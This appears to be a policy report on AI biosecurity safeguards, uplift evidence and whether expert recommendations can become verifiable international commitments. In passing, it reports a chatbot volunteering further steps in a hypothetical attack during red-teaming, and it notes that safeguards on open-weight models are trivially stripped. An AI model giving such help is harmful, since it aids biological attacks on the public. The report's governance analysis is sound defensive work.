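# Whether AI biosecurity safeguards agreed by experts in different countries can become enforceable, verified commitments

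## The risk, the safeguards and what verification means

AI biosecurity safeguards are technical and organisational measures that make it harder to misuse AI systems for biological harm. The companies that build the most capable systems already apply some of them to their own products, and experts from the United States, China, Russia, India and Europe have jointly called for such safeguards. The experts' recommendations are not binding on any government and provide no inspectors or other means of checking who follows them. Rival states could rely on such promises only if each side could check that the other complies and any party that cheated could expect consequences.

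### Two kinds of model

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a wide range of data, mostly text and computer code, and can do many kinds of tasks. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and do narrower jobs in the life sciences. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into, and Evo 2 generates long stretches of DNA.

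A malicious user could ask a general-purpose model to explain published science, help plan an experiment and suggest why the last attempt failed. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting in virology on which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. Biological models can also produce new designs. Researchers have used two of them, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 proved viable in laboratory tests. A new sequence is not necessarily dangerous, however, and according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet designed a novel human pathogen with AI and validated it in the laboratory.

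Software agents may bring the two together. An agent is a general-purpose model that can call other programs and act on the results, so it could operate a biological model for someone without the training to do so. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could manage the initial interactions with such tools. The study leaves for further testing whether they can handle the harder work of design.

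Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the US research organisation RAND, sorts the resulting dangers into three groups in a RAND podcast (2026). AI could lower the barriers to acquiring a biological weapon ("uplift"), help someone get past the controls on materials, or make it possible to create agents that do not occur in nature.

### What still stands between a design and a weapon

Getting information is a small part of carrying out a biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra writes that a would-be attacker must also obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is learned at the laboratory bench and that written instructions convey badly.

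Experiments suggest that AI helps far more with computer-based tasks than with physical laboratory work. An early OpenAI study of 100 participants, summarised by Chan and colleagues, found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant gain over internet access alone. By 2026, another team had reported that novices with AI assistance were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. However, a randomised trial found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Newer models have since replaced those, so the trial does not establish the limits of current ones, and at least one later analysis argues that researchers have overrated tacit knowledge as a barrier.

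Some sceptics mainly doubt that people capable of a biological attack would want to carry one out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. That is good evidence against expecting frequent attacks, but much weaker evidence about rare, enormous ones, such as the events in RAND's work, which are at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position. It says the tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses, but cannot invent a virus from nothing or remove the need for laboratory supplies.

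Scientists have reached no consensus on the level of risk, says David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. They can't settle the dispute with a full experiment. "You can't test biology end to end," Guerra says in the same article, because the test would require someone to build a bioweapon. Any rule about dangerous capabilities will therefore have to use proxies, and states that distrust each other will have to agree on which ones to use.

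### How companies classify their own models

The closest thing to an agreed measure at present is the thresholds that companies set for themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses that label for a model that could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but was applying the matching safeguards as a precaution.

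Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help someone with a basic technical background" make known chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on an earlier Claude model, describes the CB-2 danger as a model that would replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel weapon.

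Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The stated reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce human experts.

These are serious assessments, but a company can change the threshold it assesses against. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of its safety policy. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the third-party policy tracker ConductAtlas, the earlier text referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the new text requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls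 the change a clarification, but judging by the tracker's summary, the new threshold looks higher. Either way, a government that wrote "CB-2" into an agreement would be relying on a definition that Anthropic can change.

### The safeguards, in the order in which they act

Developers can apply the earliest safeguard before they train a model, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Another team later got around the exclusion by training the finished model further on such data, but recovered only modest capability.

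Next, before release, the developer tests the model for capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could materially help someone cause large-scale biological harm. Companies often bring in specialist evaluators for this, such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. The results help the developer judge how strong the later safeguards need to be, but testing does not block anything by itself.

Two safeguards operate once people can use a general-purpose model. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Chan and colleagues explain that refusal training does little for biological models, because a system that works on sequences cannot detect its user's intent. Classifiers protect only while they are switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin,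 2026) describes an 11-month gap in this protection, which the public knows about because Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report.

A filter strict enough to stop a weapon-builder will also stop a vaccine researcher, and vetted access addresses this problem. The broader safeguards on Opus 5.5 restrict some biology research capabilities that have both good and harmful uses. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose work suffers can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users before giving them advanced capabilities.

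Usage monitoring is meant to catch what the filters let through. Anthropic has published five cases in which users' work could have supported the development of biological weapons, and it banned the accounts. The users were working scientists, and the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A review of 30 days of activity found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning features, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Monitoring can therefore detect concerning behaviour, but the purpose behind it usually remains a matter of judgement.

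The last safeguard, synthesis screening, lies outside the AI industry. Companies that make custom DNA or RNA check orders and customers before making or shipping the material. Screening takes place where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, so it can work whichever AI model the customer used, if any.

Most of this sequence assumes a hosted model, which runs on its developer's or another provider's servers and is used over a network. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer block a request, vet a user or watch for misuse. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and, in her word, "trivial".

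### Why the safeguards come in layers

Any of these measures can fail, so biosecurity specialists plan for failure. RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026) proposes nine mitigations. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for openly released models and managed access to sensitive ones. One expands product and customer screening for the biological precursors of a weapon. Two support detection through real-time monitoring of AI use and the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The remaining three, early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response, are meant to deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed and attackers more likely to be caught.

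The mixture reflects the range of possible attackers. A lone individual with little money or training may give up after losing access to information or materials. A state weapons programme can work around such obstacles, and RAND expects it to respond only to the prospect of detection and higher costs, if it responds at all. An agreement on AI safeguards would therefore mostly protect its parties against individuals and small groups, whom all of them have reason to fear, and would do little to restrain a party's own weapons programme.

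RAND also found that several of the mitigations become less effective if the United States acts alone. A customer refused by one country's DNA suppliers can try a supplier elsewhere, and a user banned by one company can switch to a foreign model or download an open one. Detection also becomes harder. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints the strategy's main points, describes an actor who probes different models, queries several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Each contact looks ambiguous, and only someone who can combine the reports can see the pattern. If the contacts are in different countries, no national authority can do this. Outbreak response depends less on other countries, since a country that can develop and distribute vaccines quickly benefits from doing so whatever its neighbours do.

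### From recommendation to treaty

Expert recommendations often come from Track II dialogue, which is talks between non-officials from different countries who cannot commit their governments. A company pledge, such as Anthropic's thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, goes further because the company controls the models. A political commitment is a public promise by a government that has no legal force. 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union made one in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged that advanced AI poses risks in biotechnology. National law lets a state impose duties on companies under its jurisdiction. A treaty creates duties between states, which then usually need national laws to carry them out.

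Safeguards do not have to go through these stages in order. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which gives a company's own pledge legal force without an international agreement.

A binding commitment is a duty under national or international law. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitment, and enforcement means imposing consequences when that evidence shows a breach. A commitment can be binding, verified or both, and enforcement is a separate matter, so a treaty is not necessarily the strongest kind of commitment. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, binds its members but has no verification system.

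The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was almost the reverse. The US State Department described it as a set of political commitments, not a treaty, yet inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored Iran's nuclear sites under it and regularly reported their findings. The deal provided for enforcement only against Iran. If Iran defaulted, the other parties could start a process to restore United Nations sanctions. The United States faced no penalty under the deal when it withdrew in 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits.

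Testing an AI model is easily mistaken for verifying that its developer has kept a commitment. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to see whether the model could speed up AI research, and did not look at biology. It had access for testing over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its work produced evidence about what the model can do. Verifying that Anthropic was keeping a promise would have required an agreed rule and an evaluator assigned to check compliance with it.

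## What experts from rival countries have agreed

Rival states need shared wording before they can agree on a rule, and people outside government have begun to supply it. In 2025 and early 2026, Chinese and Western experts or institutions endorsed three texts on AI and biology: a list of 20 recommendations to governments, a joint statement by one American and one Chinese organisation, and an open statement by individual scientists and policy specialists. The texts overlap in substance, and some people backed more than one.

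### The INHR recommendations

The longest text, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), came out of a Track II dialogue that deals mainly with the safety of AI in military systems. INHR, an organisation with a US parent body and a branch in Geneva, hosts the dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The participants are retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and business people from 13 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on the overlap between AI and biotechnology, often written "AIxBio". According to the *Recommendations*, the group met in Thailand, in the United States and online, and consulted other specialists in Geneva and Shanghai during 2025.

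INHR scheduled the launch for 12 December 2025 as a 45-minute side event at the BWC meetings in Geneva. The invitation, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025), lists speakers from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the United Service Institution of India. A side event presents a text to delegates but gives it no standing in the treaty's proceedings.

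Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, a plant science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the Indian institution and the Johns Hopkins center. No government or developer of a leading general-purpose model endorsed them. Working group members took part as individuals, and INHR warns that the text may not reflect all their views. CNAS experts helped draft the text, but CNAS has a policy of not making institutional endorsements, so its absence from the list does not indicate disagreement.

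Russian support is weaker than the original list of endorsers suggests. In an undated and apparently later version, INHR lists 15 endorsers. This version adds Pour Demain, from Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, from Hong Kong, but omits St Petersburg State University, the only Russian endorser on the original list. INHR does not explain the omission. Russian experts did take part in the wider dialogue.

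Of the 20 recommendations, three concern training and awareness, eight safety testing and industry practice, five national governance, and four international cooperation. They apply to highly capable general-purpose and biological models, and only to harms that could have a global impact.

The sixth recommendation is the firmest. Governments should "require" regular safety evaluations for capabilities of concern, and "actively consider" consequences when an evaluation finds one. But the endorsers recommend only that governments "consider" the measures on the list, including this one. Any consequences would also follow from finding a dangerous capability in a model, not from a state breaking its commitments.

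The wording seems softer where the commercial stakes are high. Governments should "establish" screening policies for makers of DNA and RNA, their customers and manufacturers of desktop synthesis machines. For openly released models, governments should analyse the benefits and risks, and consider when it might be appropriate to limit access to a model's weights, code or training data. If competition keeps companies from adopting good practice voluntarily, governments should "consider the utility of" mandates and weigh them against lost innovation.

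The drafters anticipated the testing problem. They want governments to build their own capacity for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what dangerous things it can do. They also warn testers against confirming a danger in the laboratory if that would create a dangerous organism or molecule, and suggest developing safe proxy experiments with the private sector. This is a sensible answer to Guerra's point that nobody can test biology end to end. However, the drafters do not name the proxies, and their four-term glossary does not define "capability of concern", "highly capable" or "high-consequence". Two governments could therefore both claim to follow the sixth recommendation while testing different models for different abilities, with different pass marks.

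The international recommendations are mostly about talking. Governments should reaffirm the norm against biological weapons, consider creating a mechanism to give BWC members scientific advice on AI, share information about threats, and hold dialogues to investigate possible agreements. A more concrete recommendation is that each government should create or designate an official technical contact point for dealing with other governments on AI and biology. Anyone could see whether a government had done so.

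### The NTI–CACDA statement and the Forum statement

In November 2025, a month before the INHR launch, American and Chinese experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations met in Beijing for a separate Track II dialogue on biosecurity. The co-chairs came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The two organisations published the outcome as the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026).

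NTI and CACDA call for seven measures, only some of which concern AI. They ask for cooperation against misuse of biology by non-state actors, joint assessment of emerging risks, investment in technical safeguards for AI in biology, and mandatory screening of synthesis orders and customers. They also want experts to develop standards for overseeing research that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Finally, they call for continued training of new biosecurity specialists and for frameworks to guard against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They say nobody should ever create mirror life.

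The call for mandatory screening is the most demanding in the three texts, because NTI and CACDA ask for a legal duty while INHR's endorsers ask only for "policies". But NTI and CACDA add that the requirements should be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which lets each country choose its own exemptions, penalties and list of dangerous sequences. They also address all seven calls to "the international community", so no particular government is accountable for any of them.

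The third text, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, has more signatories but makes more modest requests. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, which brings together policymakers, AI developers and biosecurity specialists, produced it in 2025, and more than 40 people have now signed it. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, the Harvard geneticist George Church, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an Anthropic employee. Guerra and Relman also signed. All signed as individuals, and none lists a Russian affiliation.

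The Forum statement mostly describes the danger. The signatories describe much the same risks as Guerra does, and add that AI could help an attacker evade disease surveillance or defeat medical treatments. They think misusing AI to design pathogens worse than natural ones could become feasible within a few years without sufficient safeguards, though they call the timeline uncertain. Their only request, one sentence long, is for governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance mechanisms and technical safeguards.

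NTI published its own, more specific proposals alongside the statement. *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* recommends that funders consider biosecurity in their decisions and that governments spread good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. Yao, Zeng and the other signatories of the statement did not sign these proposals.

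### The requests side by side

| Text | Action asked for | Who must act | Verb | Anything measurable? | Checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INHR, no. 6 | Regular safety evaluations of AI models | Governments | "Require" | No threshold, test or timetable | None between states |
| INHR, no. 7 | Red-teaming of models | Governments | "Oversee or develop" | No | A government tests models itself, with no role for other states |
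| INHR, no. 10 | Possible limits on openly released models | Governments | "Analyze", "consider" | No | None |
| INHR, no. 16 | Synthesis screening | Governments | "Establish" | Customer and order checks named, but no standard | None |
| INHR, no. 19 | An official contact point for other governments | Governments | "Create or designate" | Yes: the contact point exists or it does not | None, but easy to see |
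| NTI and CACDA, no. 3 | Technical safeguards for AI in biology | "The international community" | "Invest in" | No | None |
| NTI and CACDA, no. 4 | Synthesis and customer screening | "The international community" | "Pursue mandatory" | Partly: a law exists or it does not | None |
| NTI's Forum statement | Governance mechanisms and technical safeguards | Governments, industry, academia, philanthropy, civil society | "Work together to develop" | No | None |

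The experts agree most clearly on who poses the threat. NTI and CACDA name non-state actors, the Forum's signatories write of "malicious actors", and INHR's endorsers want information sharing to support counter-terrorism. On synthesis screening, INHR's endorsers ask for much the same thing as NTI and CACDA, while the Forum's signatories mention screening only as a defence that AI might defeat. They agree less on evaluations. INHR's endorsers want regular tests of AI models, whereas NTI and CACDA want joint assessment of biological risks in general, which need not involve testing a model.

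The three texts involve some of the same people and organisations, so they are not independent findings. Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University signed the Forum statement and was on the programme for the INHR launch, and his centre endorsed the INHR text. Jaime Yassif signed the NTI–CACDA statement as co-chair and the Forum statement as an individual. Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed the Forum statement, and Concordia AI endorsed the INHR recommendations. Repeated agreement within a small group is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than three independent texts would be, although it does show that the group has continued to agree.

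The experts left out state weapons programmes almost entirely. INHR's endorsers come closest by calling for a stronger BWC, but they do not ask any state to account for its own laboratories. This omission is easy to defend because AI safeguards could do little against a state programme. Their silence on inspection and penalties matters more, because each country's safety depends partly on the other's DNA suppliers. Even an agreement aimed only at terrorists would need a way to check whether those suppliers' screening works.

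### How far the Tianjin Guidelines travelled

INHR's drafters cite an earlier expert code, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, as "a useful example and precedent" for the codes they would like industry to help shape. The guidelines do not cover AI, but they went from a university to the members of a treaty, which is the route these newer texts would have to take.

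The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines began as a model code by scholars at Tianjin University, which China and Pakistan submitted to a Biological Weapons Convention review conference in 2016. In January 2021, Tianjin, Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies, began turning the code into a shorter set of principles. The three organisations worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2022). They also took comments from scientists and governance experts in more than 20 countries (Gronvall, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*).

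The resulting ten guidelines are undemanding. Under them, scientists should consider biosecurity at every stage of their research and weigh the benefits of publishing a finding against the risks. Institutions should set up oversight and train their staff. The guidelines are voluntary, and there is no reporting on who complies.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, endorsed the code in July 2021. *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* (Bugos, 2021) reports that the US State Department called the endorsement "an excellent first step" in a statement to Arms Control Today. The department would not comment on China's decision to take the code to the BWC. A few months earlier, its annual compliance report had raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. American officials could welcome a code with Chinese origins while doubting China's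 compliance with the treaty, partly because the code had no bearing on those doubts.

*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a working paper by China and Pakistan that Brazil co-sponsored, then asked the BWC's Ninth Review Conference to endorse the guidelines and encourage their voluntary use. It also proposed that members share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report on this to the following review conference. This would have been a modest form of follow-up, covering publicity but not compliance.

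The proposal to endorse the guidelines had wide support. At a side event during the conference in late 2022, delegates from Brazil, Pakistan, the Philippines, Cuba and Russia backed it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But the conference worked by consensus, and negotiators removed the endorsement from the final document to reach agreement. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, lists it in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) among several proposals dropped despite broad support. In CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), he calls the method "consensus by deletion". China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that the guidelines had "received wide support", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022).

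In August 2026, governments still disagreed about whether and how a BWC working group should mention the guidelines in its draft report for the next review conference, due in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States proposed deleting the sentence on the guidelines, while Iran wanted the group to "take note" of them instead of "acknowledging" them. China pointed out that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". That account does not give the American delegation's reason, which makes the change since 2021 hard to interpret. The working group is due to meet again on 7–11 December 2026, but any wording it agrees on will be provisional, because members are not committed to any paragraph unless they adopt the whole report.

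The content of the code is unlikely to explain all this, because any government that accepted it could have ignored it without consequence. The problem was largely the forum, where a single objection can remove a sentence and where countries were also arguing about other issues. *What's Next?* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), recounts that the 2022 conference took place amid Russian allegations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and that negotiators also cut every reference to gender and to the COVID-19 pandemic.

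In 2015, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty banning those weapons, commissioned a similar code for chemists, the Hague Ethical Guidelines. Professional associations included it in their training. Gronvall and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the Tianjin code, attribute part of the guidelines' success to the organisation's support. By contrast, the BWC had only a three-person support unit in 2022 and no comparable body to adopt a code on its members' behalf.

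### What Track II agreement is worth

Supporters of unofficial talks can point to a text written by experts that officials in Washington and Beijing both followed closely. It became draft language in a treaty negotiation, and although governments have argued about how warmly to mention it, it gave them something to work from. The newer texts could do the same if official talks between the United States and China take up biology. The contacts between experts may matter as much as the texts. NTI says its dialogue with CACDA will continue, and NTI and Concordia AI have started a working group on how to evaluate the biological abilities of AI systems. Seismologists from rival states once did comparable groundwork for nuclear test bans.

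In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast that draws on seven years of unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman stress the importance of continuing the dialogue despite the wider rivalry, and discuss shared concern over biological risks. People who take part in such talks tend to value them. Still, Hass and Edelman's experience is good evidence that Chinese and American experts can talk seriously about the subject for years, though it is weaker evidence that governments will act on what they hear.

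The opposing argument is that the experts agreed easily because signing did not require anyone to open a laboratory to inspection, delay a product or hand over a customer list. They focused on a threat that all governments share and left each country to follow its own laws. The Tianjin code was voluntary, but it still stalled when it reached a body where governments had to commit themselves. A binding rule on AI models would presumably face much more resistance because it would affect companies' secrets and national security.

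This criticism is mostly right about what the texts commit anyone to, but it does not explain why they are so cautious. If making a statement had no consequences, the experts could have called for inspectors as well. Leading AI scientists from China and the West came close to doing so in a 2024 statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They recommended an international body that would help develop, and eventually audit, AI safety regulations across jurisdictions. So unofficial talks between rivals can produce a proposal for verification. The biology groups may have held back because they wanted wording their governments could accept, or because they had not worked out what an inspector would examine. The texts don't show which explanation is correct, but if it is the first, the modest wording is a useful guide to what officials might accept.

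A better guide would be whether governments adopt any of the requested measures that outsiders can observe. Naming a contact point is the easiest, and a government could do it without trusting anyone. Mandatory synthesis screening would be a more serious sign, because it imposes costs on a country's own companies. Foreigners could read such a law, but none of NTI, CACDA or INHR's endorsers has proposed a way to check from abroad whether suppliers obey it.

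## Turning a recommendation into a rule that can be tested

INHR's endorsers want regular safety evaluations of "highly capable" AI models for "capabilities of concern", but they leave each state to choose its own models, tests and pass marks. A checkable rule would have to settle at least six matters, and might read like this:

1. The rule covers every general-purpose model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power, and every biological model of a type on an agreed list.
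2. A model has a capability of concern if access to it at least doubles the success rate of people with basic scientific training on an agreed set of harmless laboratory tasks.
3. Before release, testers measure the model's abilities with its safeguards switched off, and then test the safeguards separately.
4. The testers work for a body that the developer does not control.
5. The developer's government sends the other parties a report on the methods and results within 30 days.
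6. If the model has a capability of concern, the developer may not release it until its safeguards pass their own test.

The wording and numbers are only examples. Rival states could dispute every line, and some disputes would be as much about science as politics.

### Which models the rule covers

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest threshold to apply. The developer can estimate it in advance, and checking it doesn't require handling dangerous biology. It suits general-purpose models fairly well, because training the most capable ones takes hundreds or thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can afford.

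A training-compute threshold suits biological models badly. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would also cover many developers. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but even that was too high to cover some well-known tools. RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes, needed at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 1/270 of the threshold, and training it would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023).

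A threshold based on biological training data would be more closely tied to what gives these models their abilities. INHR's endorsers make a similar suggestion, asking governments to consider limiting open access to models trained on "high volumes of sensitive biological data". But volume is a rough guide to ability, because data quality matters so much for biological models. A threshold that counted only DNA and protein sequences would also miss chatbots, which learn much of their biology from ordinary text.

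Measured capability is closest to what states worry about, and INHR's endorsers favour it for national standards. However, nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so measured capability cannot determine which models need testing. A workable rule would probably use compute or a list of model types to choose which models to test, and measured capability to decide what happens after the test.

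| Threshold | What a checker would need to see | What rival states could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Records of chips and training time | Whether to count later fine-tuning, or training on another model's answers; whether efficiently trained models escape the rule |
| Biological training data | The data, which companies often treat as a trade secret | Which data are "sensitive"; whether a small, well-chosen set matters more than a large one |
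| Measured capability | The results, and ideally the test itself | The choice of test, the pass mark and how hard the testers tried |

Deciding which biological models belong on the list would itself cause a dispute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warns that governments cannot identify the riskiest biological tools by who developed them, because a broad range of universities and companies build the leading ones.

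Defining what a test should cover is also getting harder. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole research project. A chatbot and a design tool that each pass a test alone could fail it when used together. INHR's endorsers therefore want evaluations to consider models, robotics and tools as a connected system. Government evaluators from several countries agree that they should test whole systems, but according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, they have not agreed how to do it.

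### What each kind of test measures

Knowledge benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They are cheap to run, can be repeated by anyone who has the questions, and measure what a model can answer on a screen. Leading models now do extremely well on them. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A year after o3's release, the US non-profit SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's fixed question sets.

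A benchmark becomes less useful once most new models score near the top. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used a statistical method from educational testing to identify the tasks that still separate stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many tasks no longer do, but a set of difficult ones still does, and recent gains have been concentrated on those. Parties to an agreement would therefore have to replace the questions regularly and renegotiate the pass mark each time.

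Expert red-teaming measures what a skilled, persistent person can get out of a model, including things that no benchmark author thought of. Stanford microbiologist David Relman described a chatbot that volunteered further steps in a hypothetical attack, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Chinese and American inspectors could disagree about this kind of transcript just as American companies and scientists have.

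Uplift studies test people rather than models, by comparing how well a group with access to AI does against a group without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with work at a computer and found that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate. A laboratory trial does the same with physical work, so it comes closest to measuring the doubling in the illustrative rule.

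Even then, the parties would have to agree on whose success to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. A model could therefore pass a test on novices and still be dangerous when used by people with that training. The comparison group would probably cause trouble too, because people given only the internet can find different material in Beijing than in Boston.

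### What happened when novices tried it in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a stand-in virus, not a dangerous pathogen. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

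On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, 4 of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), which narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group but was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish them.

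So few people finished that the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, though they estimated an 85.5% probability that it helped.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

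The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several from OpenAI, including o3. Participants also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after they came out in the last weeks of the trial. All of these models were more than a year old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

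A lack of tacit knowledge may explain less of the weak result than it first seemed to. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, re-examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces, but only 12 completed the task, so the others seemed to have failed at the physical work. Many had actually requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the physical work could have been as high as 41%.

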